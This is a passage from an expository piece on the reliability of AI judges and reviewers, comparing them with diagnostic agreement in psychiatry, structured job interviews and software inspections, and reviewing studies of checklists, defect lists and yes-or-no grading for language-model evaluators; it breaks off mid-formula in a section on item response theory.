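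Before these results came out, Spitzer had objected to the DSM-5 team's proposal to accept a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. The team had justified that range partly on the grounds that some other medical diagnoses do no better. In their letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) answered that psychiatric researchers had long regarded anything below 0.4 as poor, and that the DSM-III trial had already reached 0.66 with separate interviews. They added that one of the medical studies the team cited, on children's skin infections, had described its own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor. In a reply printed with the letter, the DSM-5 team argued that selected patients and weak safeguards for independence had probably inflated the older figures.

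The team also had reasons for its method. Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* quotes the team's statistical consultant, Helena Kraemer, on the value of separate interviews, which capture changes in the patient as well as differences between clinicians. Clinicians rarely use standardised interviews in routine care, so a trial that required them would not show how the manual performs there.

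Ordinary interviews can't fully explain the low result for depression, because the DSM-III trial used them too, as Regier and colleagues point out. Dallas and Houston provide stronger evidence. The same centres used the same procedure for depression and PTSD, but obtained a kappa more than twice as high for PTSD. Something about depression or its criteria made it harder to diagnose consistently.

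*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the criteria cover a very wide range of illness, from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. Regier and colleagues add that many patients have several disorders at once. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems separately, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, so they agree only on PTSD. The DSM-III had limited such disagreement with a hierarchy in which some diagnoses ruled out others, but later research showed that the hierarchy discarded useful clinical information. Similarly, when one mistake in a program causes several faults, one AI reviewer may list every fault and another only the mistake.

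It remains unclear whether the DSM-5 made diagnosis more or less reliable overall. Rachel Cooper notes in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* (Mad in America, extracted from a 2014 book) that the DSM-5 trials never compared the new criteria directly with the old ones. They also differed from the DSM-III trial in the time between interviews and in how finely they divided the disorders. Beck (1962) had recommended varying such factors systematically to see how each affects reliability. Cooper also doubts that one threshold for kappa can suit every purpose. A disagreement between depression and anxiety matters little to a counsellor who would offer the same therapy for both, but it matters a lot if the diagnosis decides which drug a patient takes.

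### Fixed questions in psychiatric interviews

A structured diagnostic interview gives every clinician the same questions to ask, which reduces differences in the information they collect and the risk of missing a disorder because nobody asked about it. *Clinical validity and intrarater and test-retest reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview* (2019) tested one such interview, based on the DSM-5, with 180 patients and 12 psychiatrists and psychologists. When two clinicians rated the same interview, kappa was above 0.70 for most diagnoses. It was lower, though still adequate, when they interviewed the patient separately, since the patient could answer the same questions differently each time.

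When a second clinician rates a recording of the first interview, the study can miss disagreements that a separate interview would reveal. *The Need for a More Rigorous Approach to Diagnostic Reliability* (2020) argues that most published kappas for personality disorders come from recordings and are therefore too high. A recording shows whether two clinicians interpret the same answers alike, but a patient who moves to another hospital will have a new interview and may give different answers.

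In 2026, Weiyi Xie and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *JAMA Network Open* of studies that gave adults a structured interview twice. According to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026), the meta-analysis combined 46 studies with 8,146 participants and found an average kappa of 0.69 overall, 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for other mental disorders. Individual values ranged from 0.55 for psychoses without a major mood component to 0.81 for opioid use disorders. Sampling error could not explain about 93% of the variation between results, so the average is of little use for judging any particular interview or disorder.

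The senior author, Laura Duncan, suggests that structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on interpreting personal experience. The high figure for opioids fits that explanation, but hallucinogen use, also a behaviour, reached only 0.59. Some of the variation may come from how common each disorder was, which also affects kappa. Duncan, quoted by the medical information service epocrates, says researchers should reconsider treating these interviews as a "gold standard".

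The meta-analysis did not compare structured interviews with open ones, so its average of 0.69 cannot show how much the structure contributed. The DSM-III trial reported a similar figure, 0.66, for ordinary interviews, but the two figures come from different patients, disorders and decades. Research on job interviews compares structured and open interviews more directly.

### What structure means in a job interview

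In an unstructured job interview, the interviewer chooses the questions and forms an overall impression. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) summarises why two interviewers might then disagree. On average, interviewers decided after about 4 minutes of a 30-minute interview and tended to spend the rest confirming their decision. In one experiment, managers who had watched a 20-minute interview answered an average of only 10 out of 20 factual questions about it correctly.

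Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 estimates of how closely interviewers agree. Judge and colleagues report that average reliability was 0.37 for unstructured individual interviews and 0.59 for highly structured ones. These figures are closer to correlations than to kappas. They measure whether two interviewers rank candidates similarly, so the improvement doesn't show that structure made interviewers equally strict.

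Conway and colleagues divided structure into three parts that an employer can standardise: the questions, how interviewers evaluate the answers, and how they combine several ratings into one. Standardising the questions made more difference when interviewers met the candidate separately than when they sat on the same panel. This would make sense if fixed questions work partly by giving interviewers the same information, since panel members hear the same answers anyway.

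Combining several ratings by a fixed rule, such as taking the average, helped, but there was no evidence that it helped when interviewers combined them by judgement. One reason may be that interviewers who agree on every separate rating can still weigh them differently. Suppose two interviewers both give a candidate 5 for technical knowledge, 2 for teamwork and 5 for planning. The average is 4 for both. If they instead form an overall judgement, one may decide that poor teamwork is disqualifying and give a 2, while the other overlooks it and gives a 5. A fixed rule also lets random errors in the separate ratings partly cancel out.

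Averaging several interviewers can do as much for reliability as structuring one interview. If their errors are independent, the reliability of the average of *k* interviewers is:

reliability of average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single interviewer. Three unstructured interviewers, each with a reliability of 0.37, would have a combined reliability of 1.11 / 1.74 ≈ 0.64, slightly higher than that of one highly structured interview. But an employer would have to pay for three interviews, and the formula fails if the interviewers share prejudices or discuss the candidate first.

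*Employment Interview Reliability*, a later meta-analysis of 125 estimates covering 32,428 people, found an average reliability of 0.74 for panels but only 0.44 for separate interviews. It distinguishes three sources of error: momentary variation in candidates' responses, changes between occasions, and differences in how interviewers evaluate the responses. Panel members see the same responses on the same occasion, so their disagreements mainly reflect differences in evaluation. They may also influence each other, for instance through changes in tone of voice. Even highly structured interviews were less reliable than expected when different interviewers conducted them separately.

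The effect of sharing an interview appears in psychiatry and in hiring:

| Setting | Same interview | Separate interviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| DSM-III trial, main mental disorders (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DSM-III trial, personality and developmental disorders (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Job interviews (reliability) | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The rows use different measures and the job interviews varied in structure, so the sizes of the gaps are not comparable. But in every row, judges agree less when they have to collect their own information.

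Structured interviews also do not remove some differences between interviewers. Judge and colleagues describe studies in which white interviewers gave higher ratings to white candidates and Black interviewers gave higher ratings to Black candidates, and structured interviews did not counteract the effect. This is a human example of the judge-by-essay variation in Sunkavalli's study.

### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

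The storage report doesn't change between readings, so two AI judges that receive it in full are like two psychiatrists at a joint interview, who hear the same answers. The higher figures in the table are therefore the fairer comparison. A kappa of 0.66 between two models would match what the DSM-III clinicians achieved with separate interviews, but the models would have had an easier task.

AI judges may gain less from fixed questions than interviewers do, because part of the benefit in interviews comes from making sure everyone collects the same information, and a judge with the whole report already has it. A question about the shared keys can still help by directing the judge to a detail it would otherwise miss. An AI reviewer that explores a large program is more like a person conducting an open interview, because it chooses which files to open, and two runs may read different ones.

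The problem of unclear criteria applies more directly to AI judges. When Dalerci and colleagues' judges disagreed about whether an answer was faithful to its source, they had the same text but defined "faithful" differently. A written definition addresses that problem for a model much as the DSM-III did for psychiatrists. The depression result suggests that even a written criterion can be too broad, or overlap too much with others, for two judges to apply it the same way.

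Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for separate human judges, because they share the model's mistakes. Their agreement is like that of one psychiatrist rating the same recording twice, which the field trials didn't measure. The formula for averaging interviewers assumes independent errors, so it doesn't apply to these runs either. Different models are more like separate judges, but they can also share errors, as most of Sunkavalli's essay judges did.

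An AI judge allows one experiment that Ward could not run, because it can start over with no memory of its first verdict. Suppose one model passes the storage report and another fails it. The evaluator can tell both models that the inventory contains old shared keys that the report doesn't mention, then ask each one again several times. If both now fail the report, the first model had probably overlooked the keys, although the hint may also have suggested that they matter. If the first model still passes the report, it has the same information as the other model but is using a different definition of "correct".

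## Narrowing the reviewer's scope and what it then misses

An evaluator who knows about the old shared keys can mention them to the judge. Usually, nobody knows in advance which weakness a report has left out, so an evaluator can at most describe the kinds of weakness to look for. This tends to help the judge find those kinds. It is harder to establish whether it also makes the judge worse at noticing everything else, because most tests contain only defects the evaluator thought of.

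### Lists, limits and base rates

One way to narrow a review is to give the reviewer a list of defect types to look for, such as missing logs and publicly readable folders. The reviewer can still report other defects unless the instructions also limit what it may report, as the "Do not report" section of Anthropic's example file does, or the reply form accepts only the listed types.

An evaluator can also tell the reviewer how common sound work is. This names no defects, but it affects how much evidence should be enough for a flag. Suppose a certain line of code appears twice as often in flawed programs as in sound ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the line doubles the odds that the program is flawed:

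| Share of programs the reviewer expects to be flawed | Odds before seeing the line | Odds after | Probability of a flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

A reviewer who expects most programs to be flawed is more likely to conclude from the line that this one is flawed than a reviewer who expects most to be sound. A language model may not calculate this way, but telling it to find flaws does suggest that the program has some.

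### Eight named flaws in trading backtests

To separate the effect of a list of flaws from the effect of saying that sound backtests were common, Ulesov and colleagues had their main judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, audit the backtests under three instructions: an open instruction with no list, one with the list of eight flaw types, and one with both the list and the statement. The judge audited each backtest once as code and once as a prose description.

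| Instruction | Code: flawed caught | Code: sound flagged | Prose: flawed caught | Prose: sound flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 39 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| List of flaw types | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| List, plus "sound work is common" | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

On code, the list removed most of the false positives, and adding the statement removed the remaining 10. That further drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 12% to 34% with the list alone and 0% to 7% with the statement added.

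The statement was true, since half of the backtests were sound. It also didn't make the judge miss more flaws, possibly because these flaws were easy to recognise once the judge knew their names. With subtler flaws, a judge that demands stronger evidence might accuse fewer sound programs but miss more flawed ones.

Without the list, most of the misses fell into a few types. With the list, the judge caught all six examples of every type.

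| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Caught in code, no list | Caught in prose, no list |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Look-ahead | The strategy uses information from the future | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Survivorship | The data contain only companies that survived | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Data snooping | The programmer tries many strategies on the same data and keeps the winner | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Overlapping labels | Training and test outcomes cover some of the same days | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
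| Unrealistic trades or costs | The test assumes prices or fees that no trader would get | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Selected exit rule | The programmer tries exit rules until one looks good | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Regime overfitting | The strategy suits only one kind of market | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Full-sample preprocessing | The program rescales early data with averages that include later data | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

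How well the researchers had hidden a flaw made little difference to whether the judge caught it. On code, the judge caught 12 of 16 obvious flaws, 11 of 16 moderate ones and 12 of 16 subtle ones. Ulesov and colleagues conclude that the model finds flaws with familiar names and misses those in a preprocessing step.

In some of the misses, the judge may have found the flaw but given it a different name, since the open instruction didn't include the labels the scoring program checked for. The open judge flagged 94% of the sound programs, so it seems unlikely that it passed 13 flawed ones as sound. Rescaling early data with later averages, for example, uses future information, so a judge without the list could reasonably call it look-ahead bias and get no credit.

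A wrong name for a flaw still matters, because the programmer may repair something else. Even with the list and the statement, the judge caught every flawed program and pointed to the right lines but proposed a remedy for a different type of flaw in 6 of the 48 cases.

A general instruction also gave uneven results on medical manuscripts. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an AI reviewer with one generic prompt caught 11 of 27 planted defects. It found five of the six errors in naming a reporting framework, but only one of nine breaches of style conventions and one of five defects in generated code. Scope explains only some of this unevenness, since a reviewer that reads the prose can't see most faults in the code behind it. Conventional programs that apply fixed rules caught all 27 defects and raised no false alarms on clean inputs.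 Such programs have the narrowest possible scope and can find only the kinds of defect that somebody wrote a rule for.

### Differences between models and assigned roles

Ulesov and colleagues gave the list and the statement to three other models as well. The results on code were:

| Model | Flawed caught | Sound flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
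| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

Three of the models have perfect recall, so a team that measured only recall would think them equally good. Yet GPT-4o mini would send 79 of every 100 sound programs to an unnecessary review. Telling a judge that sound work is common evidently doesn't stop every model from wrongly flagging it. All four models are small or inexpensive, and the gap could be much narrower among the strongest models of 2026.

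The researchers also varied the role that the instruction assigned to DeepSeek, with everything else unchanged. As an "auditor" it caught all 48 flawed programs and flagged no sound ones. It also caught all 48 as a "quant reviewer" and as a "skeptical reviewer", but flagged 1 sound program in the first role and 5 in the second. As a "risk manager" it caught 46 and flagged 6 sound programs. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order of the roles is uncertain. There is no sign that asking for scepticism improved the audit, though the "auditor" role had already caught every flawed program. A role isn't formally part of the scope, but here it seems to have worked like a hint about how common flaws are.

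The study used only synthetic variations of a fixed set of strategies. Each flaw type had six flawed backtests, so the result on a single backtest changes recall for that type by 17 percentage points. The judges attempted each audit once, so the study doesn't measure variation between runs. The researchers also prepared a set of 16 items for human auditors but never completed that comparison. The main limitation concerning scope is that every planted flaw belonged to one of the eight listed types, so a judge that ignored everything outside the list could still have had perfect recall.

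### Defects that nobody listed

A checklist helps a reviewer find the flaws it names, because recognising a named flaw is easier than thinking of it unprompted. But it can also make the reviewer more likely to miss other flaws. A reviewer that has dealt with every item may treat the job as finished, and if its time or the length of its answer is limited, the listed items leave less room for anything else. If the reply form has no space for other flaws, they go unreported even when the reviewer notices them.

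Whether restricting a reviewer to a list is worthwhile depends on what share of the real defects the list covers. Suppose an open reviewer catches 73% of all defects, as DeepSeek did on code, while a reviewer restricted to a list catches every listed defect and nothing else. Suppose also that adding an open question to the list lets the reviewer catch half of the unlisted defects too.

| Share of real defects on the list | Open review catches | List only catches | List and open question catch |
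|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 73% | 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 75% |

The restricted reviewer beats the open one only if the list covers more than 73% of the defects. In the backtest study, the list covered all of them, which corresponds to the top row.

Asgari and colleagues in effect tested the lower rows. To the inventory of each of 12 invented companies, they added one weakness that whoever wrote the original checks had not planned for, such as the old shared keys. They wanted to see whether the judge, Claude Sonnet, would notice that a report that had been correct for the original inventory was now incomplete. The table compares the hand-written checks with a checklist that a model had revised after seeing 36 reports with their correct verdicts.

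| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Reports with planted flaws caught | Unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written checks | 35 of 36 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 12 |
| Revised checks with an open question | 30 of 36 | 60 of 60 | 12 of 12 |

The hand-written checks caught almost all the flaws their author had anticipated but no others. An evaluator who tested them only on planted flaws would not have discovered this limitation.

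The two checklists differ in several ways, but the judge seems to have caught these omissions because of the open question about any other weakness in the inventory. It missed most of them again when later revisions removed or narrowed that question. The question doesn't explain why fewer correct reports passed. All six failures came from checks that the model had written before it saw any correct verdicts.

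In the storage case, the open question included a list of three minor matters for the judge to ignore, such as missing resource locks, because a good report may leave them out. Without that list, a judge that applied the question literally would have had to fail correct reports for omitting them. An open question can therefore work well with a list of things to ignore.

It's less clear whether the hand-written checks made the judge worse. When the lenient free-form judges assessed 12 reports with a planted omission, Sonnet passed all 12, Haiku passed 10 and Opus passed 9. A narrower scope could therefore hardly have made Sonnet miss more. Opus may have become worse, since it caught 3 of the 12 omissions without a checklist and none of the unanticipated ones with the hand-written checks. But these were different omissions, and three reports are too few to show a decline.

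The perfect score for the open question also needs qualification. The storage company was one of four whose reports the model had studied while revising the checklist, and those examples mentioned the old keys. The model had no such hint for the other eight companies, and the judge still caught all eight omissions, but eight out of eight is compatible with a true rate as low as about two thirds.

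The judge also had the complete inventory, so it only had to compare a short report with a short list of facts to answer the open question. The same question would be much harder for a reviewer of a scientific paper or a large program, who has no inventory of everything that should be there.

### Structured interviews and missed diagnoses

In psychiatry, structured interviews have often led clinicians to search more widely. The Rhode Island Methods to Improve Diagnostic Assessment and Services (MIDAS) project brought research interviews into an ordinary outpatient practice. Zimmerman and Mattia (1999), in *Psychiatric diagnosis in clinical practice*, compared 500 patients who had the usual unstructured interview with the next 500, who had a structured one. Over a third of the structured group received three or more diagnoses, against under 10% of the other group. Fifteen disorders, including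 mood, anxiety and eating disorders, were diagnosed more often in the structured group.

The researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random, because the practice changed its method after the first 500. But the groups were similar in background and scored similarly on symptom questionnaires, so a sudden change in the patients is an unlikely explanation. Three other research groups later obtained the same result, according to Zimmerman (2015), in *Does the Adequacy of Clinicians’ Diagnostic Practice in Routine Clinical Settings Matter?*

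Clinicians in an unstructured interview may ask about anything but tend to pursue the most pressing complaint, so in this case the fixed list covers more than they would on their own. Similarly, the judge in DeepSeek's open audits could report any flaw but mostly identified the well-known ones.

Missing information explains at least part of the gap. In a comparison Zimmerman describes, clinicians diagnosed borderline personality disorder much less often than interviewers using a structured interview did. When the clinicians received the information from that interview, they made the diagnosis more often, so they hadn't simply been reluctant to use the label.

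Structure didn't increase every diagnosis. More than half of the patients who reported a previous diagnosis of bipolar disorder did not have it according to the structured interview. Wrongly diagnosed patients outnumbered those whose bipolar disorder had been missed by three to one. Similarly, the backtest list led to more catches and fewer false accusations.

In their German study, *Frequency and correlates of inaccurate psychiatric diagnoses in 401 adults*, Nöhles, Adam and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of comparing different patients. They gave a structured interview to people already in hospital with a diagnosis of depression and compared the results with their own doctors' recorded diagnoses.

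| Additional disorder | Recorded by the treating doctors | Found by structured interview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anxiety disorders | 7.5% | 45.1% |
| Substance use disorders | 11.0% | 28.4% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 10.7% | 23.7% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Eating disorders | 3.5% | 7.2% |

Some of the difference may not be due to oversights. All of these patients had suicidal thoughts, and a doctor might well notice anxiety, regard it as part of the depression and record only the main diagnosis. The structured interview can also be wrong, since two such interviews with the same patient often disagree.

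It is also uncertain how much the extra diagnoses help patients. In 2015 Zimmerman knew of no study testing whether fuller diagnosis improves their outcomes, and he did not require structured interviews in the clinic he directed. Many common drugs work for several disorders, so a patient may get suitable treatment despite an incomplete diagnosis. The storage company would benefit more directly from a longer list of findings, because it can replace the old keys only if someone reports them.

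### Checklists in software inspection

Psychiatric interviews gain coverage partly because the clinician collects new answers from the patient. An AI judge that already has the complete document can't gain coverage this way, so software inspection is a closer comparison. In an inspection, several people look for faults in the same specification or program.

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment on inspection methods with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta's paper of the same title reports a repeat of the experiment with 18 professional developers. Teams of three had two hours to look for faults in a specification for either a car's cruise control or a water-level monitoring system. The first specification contained 26 known faults and the second 42, all of which had arisen naturally.

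Every reviewer received a general classification of faults, and the "ad hoc" reviewers got nothing else. The checklist reviewers also had detailed questions from industrial checklists, such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one particular class of fault. One scenario dealt with inconsistent data types, another with incorrect functions, and a third with missing or ambiguous functions.

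The checklist didn't help teams find more faults. Among students, the checklist and ad hoc teams did about equally well. Among professionals, the checklist teams did significantly worse, finding about 16% of the faults on average, compared with 26% for the ad hoc teams and 38% for the scenario teams. These averages come from only four inspections per method, and teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them, so unusually able teams could have influenced the result. But the students' scenario teams also did better, finding 51% of the faults, compared with 35% for the other two methods.

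Later experiments have also found little benefit from checklists. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) reports no significant difference between checklist and ad hoc reviewers in the faults they found, their effort or their false positives. It also cites an experiment by Lanubile and Visaggio in which reviewers using the two methods found similar shares of the defects.

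This result may not conflict with the backtest study, where a list of types raised recall from 73% to 100%. The ad hoc reviewers in Porter and Votta's experiment already had a list of fault types, so they started closer to DeepSeek's second instruction than to its first. The researchers attribute the checklist's weak performance to its questions, which were too general and gave reviewers no method for answering them. The backtest list was much more specific, and it matched the planted flaws exactly.

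The scenarios also provide some evidence that reviewers given a narrow scope still report some unlisted defects. Porter and Votta estimated that more than half of the faults fell outside all three scenarios, so a team that reported only what the scenarios covered would have found less than half. Yet the student teams averaged 51%, and the best one found 74% of those in the water-level document.

A narrow task therefore doesn't have to keep a reviewer from noticing other faults, at least when the reviewer is human and free to report them. This might not hold for an AI judge that can only answer the questions on its checklist. Narrow AI reviewers, like Anthropic's agents that each look for one class of problem, would be more like the scenario teams if every agent could also report anything else it noticed.

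### AI reviews of agent instruction files

In all of these experiments, somebody could write down what a good review should find. This is harder for agent instruction files, the text files that tell a coding agent which commands to run and rules to follow in a project. No compiler or test can show whether such a rule is true, up to date or necessary, so human review is the main safeguard.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected human reviewers' comments on proposed changes to these files and checked that the concerns were valid. They then gave three AI products access to the whole project and had them review 446 of the changes. They counted a human concern as found only if the AI review raised the same concern in the same direction.

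| Product and model | Human concerns found, out of 1,912 | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 25 | 1.3% |
| All three combined | 132 | 6.9% |

For 78% of the changes, none of the products found any of the human reviewers' concerns. Recall was highest where a reviewer could check a claim against the project. For example, Claude Code and Codex each found 9 of 134 concerns about commands or links that would not work. Recall was close to zero for comments that a rule was trivial, with the three products together finding at most 1 of 146. In one review, OpenCode praised a file for its correct folder structure, although the human reviewer had pointed out that the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

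The largest group of human comments, 648, were about something missing from the file. The best product found 27 of them, about 4%. Asgari and colleagues' judge found every unanticipated omission, but it could compare the report with an inventory. These reviewers had the project's files, which don't list what the instructions should contain.

A recall of 3.9% doesn't mean that the product missed 96% of all defects, because human reviewers also overlook defects and the product got no credit for valid findings that no human had raised. Many of the missed concerns did matter, though. Where the outcome was clear, the people who wrote the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed. That figure is pushed up because Yang and colleagues had used such reactions as one sign that a concern was valid.

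Yang and colleagues attribute the low recall to the nature of the task. Their experiment can't establish that, because they ran each product's normal review without telling it which concerns to look for. Products built to review code may not examine a text file closely. About a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't address the instructions at all. The study cites a benchmark of ordinary code review in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the expected problems, so the products' usual scope could be a large part of the explanation.

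A direct test would be to give the same reviewers the 16 types of concern that Yang and colleagues identified, much as Ulesov and colleagues named eight flaws. The list would probably help most with broken links and outdated commands, which a reviewer can check in the project. Asking whether each rule is necessary would at least make the reviewer consider it, but answering well may require knowledge that only the project's maintainers have.

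## Replacing one verdict with yes-or-no questions

Given a list of defect types, a judge knows what to look for but still decides how much each finding counts. A checklist with a fixed scoring rule sets this in advance. Judges seem to agree more when they use one, although the best-known estimate of the gain is probably too high.

### How CheckEval produces a score

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CheckEval*, developed a checklist method for grading summaries and chatbot replies. It has five steps:

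1. People choose a quality to grade, such as fluency, and divide it into aspects. For fluency, these are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write a few yes-or-no questions about the aspects, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. "Yes" always means better.
3. A language model adds related questions (are all the sentences complete?) and more detailed ones (are people's and places' names spelled correctly?).
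4. The model removes questions that repeat others or don't fit the quality.
5. The judge answers every remaining question, and its score is the share of yes answers. For example, 15 yes answers to 20 questions give 0.75.

The fluency checklist started with 4 questions, grew to 39, and ended with 35. The checklists for the other qualities ended with 20 to 31 questions each. People choose the aspects because language models, when given that task, often confused qualities such as coherence and fluency.

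One of the paper's examples is a conversation about concerts. A speaker mentions that the Foo Fighters once played so loudly that New Zealand's earthquake monitors detected it. The chatbot replies that it thinks it has heard that before and thinks it was really cool. To grade how natural this reply is, the judge answers eight questions, shortened here:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the reply avoid needless repetition? | Yes |
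| Does each sentence relate to the topic? | No |
| Is the overall message clear? | Yes |
| Does each sentence have a clear meaning? | Yes |
| Is the tone consistent? | Yes |
| Does the reply avoid jargon? | Yes |
| Is it free of major grammatical errors? | Yes |
| Is it free of ambiguous terms? | Yes |

The reply scores 7/8, or about 0.88. Human raters gave it the top mark, while a judge using G-Eval, an earlier method that asks for one overall score, gave it 2 out of 5. The checklist also shows where the reply lost its point, which G-Eval's single score does not.

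At least three of the eight questions ask about clarity, so clarity counts at least three times as much as staying on topic. Lee and colleagues tried weighting the questions to match human scores more closely, but most judges did no better. The method also has trouble separating very poor replies from even worse ones, because a judge may answer no to nearly every question about whether these replies use the facts provided.

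### How much agreement improved

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, mainly on news summaries from SummEval and conversations from Topical-Chat. They used a third dataset to test factual consistency. They report that the checklists raised average agreement between judges by 0.45.

The paper doesn't show how it calculated this number. It matches the average gain in Krippendorff's alpha over G-Eval on the two main datasets, taken across all 12 judges and five subgroups of them. With Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, the same average is only about 0.23. The results for all 12 judges include a test in which the researchers converted G-Eval's scores to yes or no:

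| Dataset and statistic | One score (G-Eval) | One score, converted to yes or no | Checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SummEval, alpha | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| SummEval, kappa | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Topical-Chat, alpha | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat, kappa | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

On complete yes-or-no data, alpha and kappa should be almost identical, as they are for the checklist. But for the baseline's converted scores on Topical-Chat, alpha is 0.06 and kappa is 0.38. The calculation probably made the baseline's alpha too low, perhaps because of how it treated missing scores, so kappa is safer to rely on. Measured by kappa, the checklist improved agreement a lot on summaries but only modestly on conversations.

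A newer experiment also suggests that the baseline was too low. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave G-Eval's instructions to five current judges and obtained an alpha of 0.54 on SummEval. This value isn't directly comparable to the baseline, because their models were more capable and their version of alpha treats a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. But it shows that single scores don't have to produce agreement close to zero.

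The comparison is also difficult because the checklist figures appear to measure agreement on individual answers, whereas the G-Eval figures measure agreement on the score for a whole quality. If the calculation pools different questions, it can also make judges look better at distinguishing summaries than they are. For example, if all the judges answered yes to a question about spelling and no to a question about jargon for every summary, kappa would be a perfect 1, but every summary would score 0.5, so the scores would not distinguish between them.

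### Clearer questions or more of them

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to less room for interpretation. Naturalness combines several things that judges may weigh differently, and they have no definition of where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also uses yes-or-no labels, because people can reproduce them, while a graded scale needs more subjective calibration.

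Another possible reason is averaging. Suppose a judge answers 25 questions and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, at random. Its score would typically vary by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 0.06, because the errors partly cancel out. A judge that answered only one question with the same error rate would reverse its verdict 10% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the questions overlap. If the 25 were five questions, each worded five ways, and the judge made the same mistake on every wording, the score would typically vary by √(0.1 × 0.9 / 5) ≈ 0.13.

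Agreement on individual answers is often high, which averaging can't explain. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators gave the same answer to 89.3% of 664 checks, with a kappa of 0.76. Narrow questions still leave some room for interpretation. When three people answered Lee and colleagues' questions about the relevance of 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53.

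Han and Kim's experiment tests the effect of wording without any averaging, because their judges always gave one score per quality. The table shows alpha on SummEval under four versions of the instructions:

| Instructions | Alpha |
|---|---:|
| Original text | 0.58 |
| Same criteria, presented as a list | 0.56 |
| List, with the most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.65 |
| List, with an equal number of other criteria rewritten | 0.57 |

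Clarifying the criteria that had caused disagreement helped, while dividing the text into a list didn't, so some of the disagreement came from unclear wording. The improvement was clear on SummEval but not on two other datasets, and it didn't bring the judges closer to human experts. Asgari and colleagues also found that the content of the checks mattered more than their layout. Their six hand-written checks passed 96% to 98% of correct reports whether they were written as separate questions, one paragraph or ratings from 1 to 5.

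The evidence on averaging is less direct. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judges rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. In one version, each judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, apparently with a checklist as guidance. In another, each judge answered every check yes or no, and a program calculated the share of yes answers. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 of the 16 chatbots in the first version and 14 in the second.

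If the judges did read the same checks both times, that rise must come from having to answer every check, from the calculation, or from both, rather than from clearer criteria. The improvement was also smaller than it sounds, because single scores already produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.986. The researchers later removed about a third of the checks and got the same ranks for all 16 chatbots. But they had chosen which checks to remove using the same judges and chatbots, which made a perfect match more likely.

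Lee and colleagues tested averaging differently, by having one judge score each Topical-Chat reply three times with G-Eval. The average of the three scores was no closer to human ratings than a single score. This is little evidence about checklists, because using different questions can also offset a judge's odd reading of any one question, and repeating the same question can't. A better test would have the same judges score the same texts with checklists of 1, 5 and 25 questions, then compare how closely the judges' final scores agree at each length.

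### Steadier scores that discriminate no better

Detailed instructions can make a judge less sensitive to small changes in wording without making it better at telling good work from bad. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate these two effects with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats an exam result as depending on both the student's ability and the properties of the questions. Here the judged text takes the place of the student, and each wording of the judge's instructions that of an exam question.

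The probability that a text receives a score of at least *k* is:

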